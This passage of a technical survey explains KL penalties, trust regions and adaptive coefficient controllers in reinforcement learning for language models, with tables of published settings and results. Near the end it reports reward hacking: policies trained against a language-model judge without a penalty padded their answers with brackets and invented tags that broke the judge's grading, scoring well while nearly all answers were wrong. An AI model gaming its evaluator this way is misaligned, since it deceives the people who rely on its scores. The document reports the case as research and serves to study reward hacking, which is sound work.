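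All these agents already used PPO's clipping, and the paper gives this as one reason why additional KL limits were redundant. The experiment shows that penalties and constraints add little to clipping, but it does not show which of them would work better alone. In a separate comparison of policy losses, the two methods with no mechanism for keeping the policy close to the one that collected the data performed worse on all five robots. Clipping ranges of 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably everywhere, though some robots did better with 0.1 or 0.5.

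### When the sampling and training copies disagree

In language model training, one program generates responses and another computes gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token because their numerical calculations differ. Long tasks widen the gap in systems that keep training while responses are still being generated. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a trainer that takes batches from a continuously filling buffer instead of waiting for generation to finish. Anyone who limits step KL therefore has to specify which copy of the old policy the limit refers to.

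Another problem is that PPO's clipping uses only the sampled token's probability ratio. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that this works badly with large vocabularies, and give the two cases in this table. The last two rows add the KL divergence, calculated with all other tokens grouped as one, and the effect of clipping at 0.2 when the advantage favours the change.

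| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability now | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Clipping blocks further change | yes | no |

Clipping blocks the small change in probability and permits the large one. Qi and colleagues propose an alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO). It masks a token, so that the token contributes nothing to the gradient, if the update would push the token's ratio further from 1 and the estimated divergence from the sampling policy exceeds a threshold δ. The simplest estimate of this divergence is the change in the sampled token's probability. With that estimate and any δ between 0.01 and 0.19, DPPO permits the small change and blocks the large one.

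The designer sets δ by hand, and theory is as little help in choosing it as it was for TRPO. Qi and colleagues prove a similar bound for responses of T tokens, in which the error term is the product of 2T(T − 1), the largest reward and the square of the largest divergence at any token. (They measure divergence by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.) For 1,000 tokens, a reward of 0 or 1 and a largest divergence of 0.01, the error term is about 200, but the expected reward can't change by more than 1.

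Their experiments give better guidance. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should eventually solve them all. DPPO came close, while two methods with no step limit collapsed despite very low learning rates. DPPO also collapsed when they measured divergence from the probabilities recomputed by the training program instead of those used by the sampling program. The limit therefore has to be centred on the policy that produced the data.

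To find the cause of the collapse, they started from an unstable method and blocked only updates in which a token in a poorly scored response had lost at least 0.5 in probability. These made up at most 0.5% of updates, but blocking them was enough to keep training stable. Training was still unstable when the threshold was raised to 0.8. In larger runs on models of up to 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit. An estimate based on the 20 most likely tokens did no better than one based on the sampled token alone.

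DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy further away. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) replaces this test with one derived from the divergence itself. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats PPO and DPPO as special cases of one method and finds that results depend strongly on which divergence the method limits and how it estimates that divergence. A threshold that works for one divergence may therefore not work for another.

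IcePop deals with the disagreement between the two programs separately. It removes a token if the ratio of its training probability to its sampling probability falls outside a fixed interval, and leaves PPO's clipping to limit the change since the last update. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, tested an interval from 0.5 to 5 (−0.69 to 1.61 on the log-ratio) on a smaller model. IcePop beat both GRPO without a KL penalty and a method that caps large ratios instead of removing the tokens. On Ring-1T, plain GRPO became unstable, and IcePop largely fixed this. However, because the interval applies to a ratio, IcePop also removes a rare token whose probability differs between the programs by a factor of ten, even if the absolute difference is only 0.0001.

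*GLM-5* (2026) uses IcePop to train its model on mathematics, science, code and tool use, and drops the KL penalty to speed up learning. The interval for IcePop is still chosen by hand. Neither this interval nor clipping limits the total distance from the starting model, and even for a single update, the limit on a whole response is loose. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that if every token's ratio stays within 0.2 of 1, the KL divergence of a response is at most 0.22 nats per token, or 223 nats for 1,000 tokens. Clipping doesn't guarantee even this bound, because it removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the range but doesn't force it to stay inside.

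## The adaptive KL controller in RLHF

A limit on step KL does not limit how far the policy ends up from the reference, and in RLHF that total distance matters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 against a reward model fitted to people's choices among four texts. They subtracted β times the log-ratio between policy and reference from each response's reward. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference. A policy that has moved further can earn more reward for that reason alone, which made the runs hard to compare.

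At the optimum, β and the reward together determine the KL. The spread in KL between seeds therefore means the runs stopped at different points short of the optimum, or their reward models differed. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues instead set a target KL and let a controller adjust β.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. None of these reasons implies a particular value for the KL divergence.

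### The update rule

After each batch, the controller compares the measured KL with the target:

e = clip( KL / target − 1, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 e)

With a target of 6 nats, a measured KL of 6.6 gives an error of 0.1 and raises β by 1%. A measured KL of 12 gives an error of 1, which the rule clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates, and a tenfold increase takes at least 116. PPO's rule for step KL can double its coefficient in a single update.

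Since log(1 + 0.1e) is close to 0.1e, log β after many updates is roughly its starting value plus 0.1 times the sum of all past errors. Engineers call this integral control. Ziegler and colleagues call their rule a "log-space proportional controller" because each change in log β is proportional to the current error. Because these changes accumulate, β can settle at whatever value holds the KL on target. If log β itself were proportional to the current error, the KL would have to stay off target to keep β away from its base value.

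The rule is closely related to dual ascent, but it adds a small multiple of the relative error to log β, whereas dual ascent adds a small multiple of (KL − target) to β. Updating log β keeps β positive and makes the speed of adjustment independent of the reward scale. If every reward doubles, the right β doubles too, and the controller can reach it in about 35 updates with the same settings. Plain dual ascent would need twice the step size to adjust as quickly.

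### Targets and results in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for continuing passages of fiction in a given style, but set β by hand for summarisation.

| Task | Setting | Response length (tokens) | Target per token (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid description | target of 6 nats | 24 | 0.25 |
| Mock sentiment task | target of 8 nats | 24 | 0.33 |
| Positive sentiment | target of 10 nats | 24 | 0.42 |
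| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | β = 0.1 | up to 75 | – |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | β = 0.03 | up to 75 | – |

The reward model's scores were standardised on samples from the reference policy, so a fixed β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward. At β = 0.1, a reward gain of one standard deviation offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence from the reference, and at β = 0.03 it offsets the penalty for about 33.

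Labelers preferred the policy trained with 5,000 human comparisons to the original model in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. These results show that training works with the controller, but the paper does not compare the controller with a fixed β on the same task, so they do not show that it improves the final policy.

The mock task shows how the controller helps when comparing reward models. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, so they knew the true reward and could vary the number of simulated comparisons. They ran five seeds for each setting with a KL target of 8 nats. Because the runs shared a target, differences in true reward mostly reflected the quality of the reward model rather than how far each policy had moved from the original model. With 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons, policies did nearly as well as those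 trained directly on the true reward.

Knowing the true reward also let them estimate the best possible policy. They sampled many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(reward/β), which gives the reward and KL of the tilted policy for that β. Repeating this for a range of coefficients traces a curve of the highest reward attainable at each KL. After training on two million continuations, the policies were still well below the curve, and longer training closed most of the gap. The vertical gap equals β times the trained policy's KL divergence from the tilted policy directly above it, by the identity given earlier for the optimal policy. Two runs can therefore have the same KL but different rewards.

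The curve covers only moderate distances because the number of samples it requires grows roughly as exp(KL), from about 3,000 at 8 nats to nearly 500 million at 20. Beyond that range, the trained policies kept earning higher rewards but their text became less natural, so the designers could not have chosen the KL target from the reward alone.

### The horizon in software versions

The published code replaces the constant 0.1 with a ratio. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reproduces the style experiments, gives the rule as

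new β = β × (1 + e × n / horizon)

where n is the number of responses since the last update. The settings are a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000 for both style tasks, although the paper gives a target of 10 for sentiment. With the paper's batches of 1,024 responses, n/horizon is 0.1024, so the two versions of the rule almost agree.

They differ for other batch sizes. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, once used the controller by default. In version 0.11.4, Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists a starting β of 0.2, a target of 6, a horizon of 10,000 and a batch size of 128. Suppose the measured KL is 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, the rule clips it to 0.2, and β is multiplied by

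1 + 0.2 × 128 / 10,000 = 1.00256

The coefficient therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.2005. Doubling it takes 271 such updates, or about 35,000 responses. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million responses, far more than this requires. A run of 20,000 responses could raise the coefficient by at most 49%, so in short runs the starting value can matter more than the target.

The library RL4LMs keeps the constant 0.1 and has no horizon, so with batches of 128 its β can change about eight times as fast as TRL's for the same target. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* describes the horizon only as a factor that controls how aggressively the coefficient changes, so a user could mistake the units of n. If a program sets n to 1 for each update instead of to the number of responses, a horizon of 10,000 limits the change in β to 0.002% per update, and β is practically constant.

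### Estimating KL from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Programs estimate it from the responses they sample. For a sampled token, let δ be the log of its probability under the policy minus the log of its probability under the reference. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

k1 = δ

k2 = δ² / 2

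k3 = exp(−δ) − 1 + δ

The average of k1 under the policy is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL divergence. k3 is k1 plus a term that averages zero, and it is never negative. The table shows all three for a short example response from Hugging Face, after one gradient step.

| Token | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
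| comma | −0.332 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| "he" | −0.043 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "would" | 0.635 | 0.202 | 0.165 |
| Total | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.227 |

According to Yao and colleagues, OpenAI used k1 for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, and DeepSeek used k3 for DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions and concluded that k3 appears strictly better than k2. The first two rows below convert his results to nats, and the last row extends the same calculation to the distance that TRL's controller targeted.

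| True KL | Standard deviation of k1 | Standard deviation of k3 | Average of k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 3.5 | about 400 | 24 |

For normal distributions, k3 is less noisy than k1 only when the KL divergence is below about 0.63 nats. At 6 nats, k3 is too noisy to be useful because rare samples with a very negative δ make exp(−δ) enormous. It therefore matters that programs apply k3 to each token and add up the results. If 24 independent tokens each diverge by 0.25 nats, for a total of 6 nats, the estimate for one response has a standard deviation of 1.9 nats with k3 and 3.5 with k1.

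Summing over the whole vocabulary at each position removes the randomness from sampling that token, but takes more computation. Several libraries offer this option. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* develops an estimator based on the related principle of Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average.

### How estimation errors reach the coefficient

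Random noise in the KL estimate does little harm at the usual targets. With the k1 estimator, a true KL of 6 nats and a batch of 128 responses, the batch average has a standard error of about 0.31 nats, or 5% of the target. At TRL's default settings, an error this large changes β by less than 0.1%, and later errors in the other direction cancel it.

At a target of 0.05 nats, the standard error is over half the target, and the rule clips many of its errors. Clipping also introduces a bias if the noise is skewed. With k3, for example, most batches can give estimates slightly below the true KL while a few give estimates far above it. The rule clips the high ones, so the true KL settles above the target.

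A lasting bias in the estimate has a larger effect, because the controller brings the estimate, not the true KL, to the target. If a program computes k2 from the log-ratio of a whole response, and these log-ratios are normally distributed, an estimate of 6 nats corresponds to a true KL of only 2.6 nats, so β ends up too high. Computing k2 for each of 24 tokens reduces the bias, and the true KL settles at about 5.4 nats.

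Sampling from the wrong policy can even reverse the sign of the feedback. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens come from the policy being scored. The same condition applies to k1. If the responses came from the reference, the average of k1 would be −KL(π₀‖π), which becomes more negative as the policy moves away. The controller would then keep lowering β when it should raise it. Outdated samples cause a milder form of this effect. RL4LMs accepts negative estimates. The test code in its source passes in a KL of −0.2 with a target of 0.1, and β falls from 0.1 to 0.098.

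Even with an accurate KL measurement, the controller works only if β affects the policy. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, where k1 gives an unbiased gradient, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) confirms. If a program instead differentiates k1 directly as part of the loss, the gradient is zero on average, so there is effectively no penalty. The controller would then keep raising β while the KL stayed above the target, which would only add noise to training.

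GRPO differentiates k3 in the loss, which, as described earlier, does not give the exact gradient of the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, concludes that the penalty then barely regularises at a reasonable β, and recommends putting it in the reward. An adaptive controller could partly compensate by raising β.

### Lag, overshoot and the wrong target

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the measured KL is zero and the error is at its lower limit. It stays there until the KL reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 updates and each lowers β by 2%, β falls from 0.15 to 0.02, leaving almost no penalty while the KL is still rising. Restoring β to 0.15 takes about another 100 updates, even if the error stays at its upper limit throughout. Control engineers call this windup. A lower learning rate can make it worse, because the KL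 rises more slowly and β has longer to fall.

After the first overshoot, the KL can oscillate, as entropy can in soft actor-critic. Suppose each update closes 1% of the gap between the KL and the value it would settle at if β stayed fixed. Suppose also that, near the target, a 1% rise in β lowers that settling value by 2%, as it does when the KL is proportional to 1/β². In a linear approximation with a gain of 0.1, the KL swings around the target with a period of about 140 updates, and each swing above or below the target is about 70% as large as the one before. Reducing the gain makes the swings slower, but they take just as long to die out.

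Hugging Face's reproduction shows how a controller can fail to prevent a sudden rise in KL. PyTorch's version of the Adam optimiser makes larger early updates than the TensorFlow version in the original code. After two passes over the first data, the estimated step KL was about six times as large as with TensorFlow. With the largest GPT-2 model on the sentiment task, the KL from the reference then reached 17.5 nats in one seed, against a target of 6. Hugging Face traced the problem to a small constant in the optimiser. Correcting it slowed the policy by making the early updates much smaller. The controller could not do this in time because it could change β by at most about 2%.

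Some runs never reach their target KL, for example because the learning rate is low or because a small change in the policy already earns nearly all the available reward. β then shrinks by 2% per update. In a run of two million responses in batches of 1,024, it would fall by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. Shrinking β is correct if the target is a KL budget that doesn't bind. But the controller lowers β to bring the KL up to the target, so it removes the penalty even from a policy that might have worked better close to the reference. If the policy later starts to exploit a flaw in the reward model, β recovers slowly, as SAC's temperature does.

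Practitioners also have to set the target before they know how far the policy needs to move. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and found that the KL used in successful runs varies with model size. The largest model was stable and effective with only a small KL budget. In well-tuned runs with a fixed coefficient, the KL grew quickly at first and then slowly. A constant target cannot reproduce this pattern, and a target taken from a smaller model could push a larger one further than necessary.

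A fixed KL target also becomes stricter per token as responses get longer. TRL's default target was 6 nats regardless of length, which is 0.25 nats per token in the 24-token style tasks but 0.006 in a 1,000-token response.

### PID control

Engineers often use PID control, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms, to reduce oscillation. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) applied it to robots that have to reach goals while keeping the cost of touching hazards below a limit. The usual method adjusts a multiplier λ on the cost by dual ascent, which Stooke and colleagues recognised as integral control. In their simulations, the cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, as is characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

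Their rule sets the multiplier to

λ = max( 0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D )

where Δ is the current cost minus the limit, I is the running sum of Δ, which the algorithm never lets fall below zero, and D is the increase in cost since the previous iteration, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the weight of each term. With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule reduces to the usual method.

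The proportional term damps oscillation because it falls to zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit, when the integral term is at its highest. In the KL example above, adding four times the current relative error to the integral term's contribution to log β would remove the swings. If the KL were 10% above target, β would then rise by about half at once, instead of by 1% per update.

On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested. Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it made the multiplier jump between extremes and reduced the reward. Across four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced violations of the limit for nearly every K_I below 0.1, which makes K_I easier to choose. On the button task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

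These gains did not appear in every setting. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID rule and the usual multiplier method, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of episodes had higher costs with PID. Both methods earned the same average reward.

PID control also depends on the reward scale when it acts on λ directly. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the starting λ and the controller's constants must be ten times as large too. Stooke and colleagues solved this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and learning was then nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. In Ziegler and colleagues' controller, only the starting β depends on the reward scale.

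Some recent work applies PID control to the KL coefficient. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses it for the original reason, to make runs comparable. The same β led to different KL divergences in models of different sizes, so the paper holds the KL at 0.15 for all of them. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the median coefficient then ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 depending on the accuracy of the lie detector. The main findings also held with a fixed coefficient, so the controller made the comparison cleaner without changing its result. A KL that is equal across models is not necessarily the best one for each model.

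Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, also targets a KL of 0.15 nats per token when training a model that works on images with tools such as zooming and cropping. During later test-time adaptation, the KL from a slowly moving average of the policy stayed below 0.2. Without the safety controls, it rose above 0.4 and accuracy collapsed. The comparison supports some limit on the KL, but it doesn't show whether PID control works better than a well-chosen constant coefficient.

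### The controller's decline

Few language-model training runs now use the adaptive rule. Lambert describes a return to small fixed coefficients or, in much training of reasoning models, to no KL penalty. Hugging Face deleted the controller when it rewrote TRL's PPO trainer. The current version of *PPO Trainer* has a fixed coefficient of 0.05 and no setting for a target or a horizon. The trainer has also moved to the experimental part of the library.

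Other libraries still include the 2019 rule almost unchanged. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* has it alongside a fixed alternative. AgentScope's *trinity.algorithm.kl_fn.kl_fn module* also has it, but leaves it off by default and sets β to 0.001.

Where programs apply the penalty probably contributed to the decline. verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* describes a penalty in the reward and another in the loss, both off by default. The adaptive option changes only the coefficient in the reward. The coefficient in the loss, where GRPO puts its penalty, is a constant with a default of 0.001. The adaptive controller in verl also starts from 0.001 by default. With a horizon of 10,000, raising β from there to 0.1 would take at least 230,000 responses.

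## Fixed coefficients, schedules and dropped penalties in language-model training

A laboratory that fixes β for a whole run sets the penalty per unit of KL divergence but does not directly control how much divergence results. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) puts typical RLHF coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05. The table below lists values for five well-known models and three recent experiments. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared a new algorithm with PPO on summarisation and dialogue. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, looked for a replacement for the KL penalty. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Tmax*, trained models to do tasks in a computer terminal.

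| Model or experiment | Reward | Place of the penalty | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | reward model | reward | 0.02 |
| Llama 2 (2023) | reward model, standardised | reward | 0.01 for the two smaller models, 0.005 for the two larger |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | reward model | loss | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 10 for a verified answer, otherwise 0 | reward | 0.01 to 0.1 tried |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | rules for accuracy and format | loss | 0.001, with a new reference every 400 steps |
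| Brown and colleagues | reward model | reward | 0.05 by default |
| Ackermann and colleagues, summaries | reward model | loss | 0.03 to 0.10 tried |
| Ivison and colleagues | automatic tests | none | 0 |

### Why the values are hard to compare

The rewards are in different units. Tülu 3 gives a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so a β of 0.05 has the same effect on the optimal policy as 0.005 with a reward of 1. Llama 2's β is measured in standard deviations of reward, while InstructGPT's is in the arbitrary units of its reward model. DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1-Zero use GRPO, which divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the effective coefficient changes from prompt to prompt.

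*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) measured how many successful groups of responses small models need in training, and repeated the measurement under twelve changes to the recipe. One change was a penalty with β = 1; the paper gives DeepSeekMath's 0.04 as a more usual value. Runs that combined this penalty with GRPO's division needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither. This fits the earlier analysis, in which the division strengthens the reward relative to the penalty.

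It also matters whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss. Implementations that put it in the reward spread it across the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes, so each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens. GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss, which leaves out those later penalties. As explained earlier, the gradient of GRPO's penalty matches that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π).

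The direction of the KL penalty can determine whether it reverses a policy's collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* studies models that may decline to answer and lose reward for errors. Such a model can learn to abstain almost always. Suppose the reference policy π₀ answers 80% of the time and the trained policy π has fallen to 0.1%. The gradient of KL(π‖π₀) with respect to the log-odds of answering has a magnitude of about 0.008, while that of KL(π₀‖π) is about 0.80. As the answer rate approaches zero, the gradients of KL(π‖π₀) and the reward both vanish, so neither pulls the policy back towards answering.

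With KL(π₀‖π), the answer rate instead settles at a floor proportional to β. The paper also calculates that, with the usual direction, the coefficient needed to prevent the collapse is above the typical range for realistic settings. Two recipes with β = 0.04 can therefore differ in whether they protect against this failure at all. (In practice the stronger pull comes from very rare samples with very large weights, so it is noisy.)

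### Finding a value by sweep

Most designers choose β by training with several values, plotting reward against KL from the reference, and picking a point. They can't use the training reward to pick it, because at the optimum a smaller β always gives at least as much training reward. They need a second measure of quality, such as scores from human raters, a stronger reward model or another language model.

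Brown and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model with a range of coefficients, using both PPO and their own algorithm, KLQ, which learns soft Q-values for each token. At the end of each run they measured the reward model's score and the KL on held-out prompts. The two algorithms produced very similar curves of score against KL.

In theory, lowering β raises both reward and KL, so the points should form a rising curve. In the experiment, the score did not rise steadily with KL, even after smoothing, and Brown and colleagues attribute this to statistical noise in training. Each run took about five hours on four A100 processors, and they could not repeat many of them. With only one noisy run per coefficient, the best point on the plot may be due to chance.

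They also used a language model to compare the two algorithms' responses at each coefficient. It compared responses to 32 prompts per dataset, in both orders, which gives 64 judgements. Even if all 64 were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 6 percentage points. KLQ won at every coefficient tested, which is some evidence in its favour, but the test was too small to distinguish between neighbouring values of β.

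A sweep also has to be repeated when the setting changes. For the summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues tried six coefficients from 0.03 to 0.08 with a one-billion-parameter model and four from 0.04 to 0.10 with a larger one. On a set of general instructions, they searched from 0.03 to 0.15. These ranges overlap, which suggests that experience with similar models and rewards narrows each new sweep considerably.

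Sweeping β does not solve every problem. InstructGPT's training made the model worse at several standard language tests, and raising β to 2, a hundred times the default, did not fully reverse the decline. Its developers added a term that rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a second form of regularisation. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference only on the training prompts, so it protects other abilities indirectly.

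### Choosing the strength after training

A designer can postpone part of the choice until the model is in use. If π_β is the optimal policy for a coefficient β, the optimal policy for β/λ is proportional to

π₀(y) × ( π_β(y) / π₀(y) )^λ

for a whole response y. The formula follows from the tilted policy, because raising exp(r/β) to the power λ gives exp(λr/β). In the three-action example, applying λ = 2 to the policy for β = 1 gives exactly the row for β = 0.5.

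Language models have far too many possible responses for this calculation. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, describe an approximation called decoding-time realignment, which works one token at a time. The program runs the reference and the trained model together and combines their logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities of each token:

λ × trained logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

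A λ between 0 and 1 gives a policy between the two models, and a λ above 1 extrapolates beyond the trained one. Running both models doubles decoding time and memory use.

The token-level version is inexact because a token's value depends on what may follow it. Suppose a token has two equally likely continuations, with exp(r/β) equal to 1 and 3. For λ = 2, the exact policy multiplies the token's reference probability by the average of 1 and 9, which is 5. The approximation averages 1 and 3 and then squares the result, which gives 4. Extrapolation therefore undervalues tokens whose continuations vary widely in quality. The method also assumes that training reached the optimum for the β it used.

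Zhu and colleagues built a related control into a single model. They added one layer at the bottom, trained only that layer on human preferences, and merged the logits computed with and without it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA tests how well the model resists common misconceptions.

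| λ | Implied coefficient | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 8.3 | 82.2 | 56.4 |
| 0.5 | 2β | 30.5 | 77.8 | 57.3 |
| 1 | β | 45.1 | 72.7 | 58.4 |
| 1.5 | β/1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 59.6 |
| 2 | β/2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 61.1 |

No row of the table is best on every test. As λ rises, Arena-Hard peaks near λ = 1.5, TruthfulQA keeps improving, and mathematics gets worse from the start. With Llama 3.1-8B, the mathematics score instead rose from 57.0% to 60.7% at λ = 1 before falling to 54.7% at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues argue that the right strength also differs between users and cultures, and that users should be able to set it themselves. The results support making it adjustable, since one training run can produce the whole table, but someone still has to decide how much mathematical accuracy to give up for more appealing answers.

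### A coefficient for each batch or pair

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. DPO minimises −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, so βΔ serves as the difference in reward between the two responses.

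The factor σ(−βΔ) scales each pair's contribution to the gradient and shrinks as the policy separates the two responses. It falls to 0.1 when Δ reaches 22 nats with β = 0.1, or 4.4 nats with β = 0.5. The coefficient thus controls how far the policy separates a pair before the pair has little effect on the gradient, and the best distance may differ between clear and doubtful preferences.

β-DPO, a method from 2024, sets the coefficient for each batch:

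β = β₀ × ( 1 + c ( batch average of β₀Δ − running average ) )

Here β₀ is the base coefficient and c sets how strongly β responds. With β₀ = 0.1 and c = 0.6, a batch whose average is 0.5 above the running average gets a coefficient of 0.13. The penalty is therefore stronger for batches whose pairs the policy already separates well and weaker for closely matched pairs.

ε-DPO, from 2025, adjusts the coefficient for each pair. It uses the same mixing of logits as decoding-time realignment to estimate how the policy would treat the pair under a slightly higher or lower β. If a lower β would separate the responses better, it lowers the coefficient, and in the opposite case it raises it. Both methods leave the designer with a base coefficient and at least one setting for the size of the adjustments. They also rely on the policy's own separation of a pair, which can be large because the preference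 is clear or because the model has memorised it.

### The case for no penalty

Developers of reasoning models have gone further and removed the penalty. *DAPO*, a 2025 paper presenting an open training recipe, argues that penalising a model's distance from its starting point serves little purpose when learning long chains of reasoning requires it to move far anyway. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without a penalty. Removing it also avoids running the reference model on every response. Recent work on terminal agents, such as *Terminal-RSI* (2026), also omits the penalty, using clipped PPO with a KL coefficient of zero.

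The argument is strongest when a program checks the answer. In RLHF, a main purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate. But a correct final answer is correct however unusual the reasoning that led to it. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models on GSM8K with a rule-based reward and with a small language model as judge, so we can compare the two situations. Both setups also rewarded formatting. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

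| Model size | Reward for correctness | No penalty (%) | β = 0.05 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | rules | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| 1.5 billion | rules | 72.9 | 72.4 |
| 0.5 billion | judge | 20.7 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 billion | judge | 1.9 | 55.5 |

With rule-based rewards, the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge's rewards, the larger model trained without a penalty earned high scores while almost all its answers were wrong. Policies trained this way filled their answers with brackets and invented tags that disrupted the judge's grading. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β, so a smaller value might have reduced performance less with rule-based rewards. The larger model's results come from single runs, but the difference between 1.9% and 55.5% is too large for that to matter much.

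The same study found that a KL penalty helped in ordinary RLHF. On general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as judge, the best KL penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% without a penalty to 16.9% at one model size, and from 21.7% to 27.6% and 44.2% to 52.8% at two others. A penalty on the size of the policy gradient, which steers training toward solutions where small changes to the parameters hardly change the reward, did better still at all three sizes. A KL penalty therefore helps protect against a faulty reward, but it may not be the best defence.

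Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also drop the penalty in RLHF. They add a correction for uncertainty about the reward and use KL only to measure drift, which helps set the size of the correction.

Automatic checks can also be faulty. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to review the tests in their first set of about 14,600 terminal tasks, and it flagged 76% of them as too weak to enforce a correct solution. In another 11%, the answer was available to the agent from the start. They repaired the faulty tasks where they could and dropped the rest. Training a nine-billion-parameter model on the repaired tasks raised its score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal work, from 49.4% to 65.6%, compared with 59.8% after training on the original tasks. They dealt with the faulty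 reward by improving it and kept β at zero.

Their runs were still unstable and often collapsed after about 300 steps. Three changes helped: computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampling 32 responses per task instead of 8, and making the computing environments more reliable. To their surprise, more reliable environments alone could make the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000. All three changes reduce errors or noise in the updates. A penalty toward the starting model might have slowed such a collapse, but it would not have removed the causes.

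Training without a reference penalty can still limit how far the policy moves at each step. Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, described earlier, which blocks updates that move a token's probability too far from its value under the policy that generated the data. Ackermann and colleagues count Kimi K2 among the models that kept a KL penalty for stability, but its objective penalises movement from the policy that produced the latest responses. This limits step KL but not the total distance from the reference.

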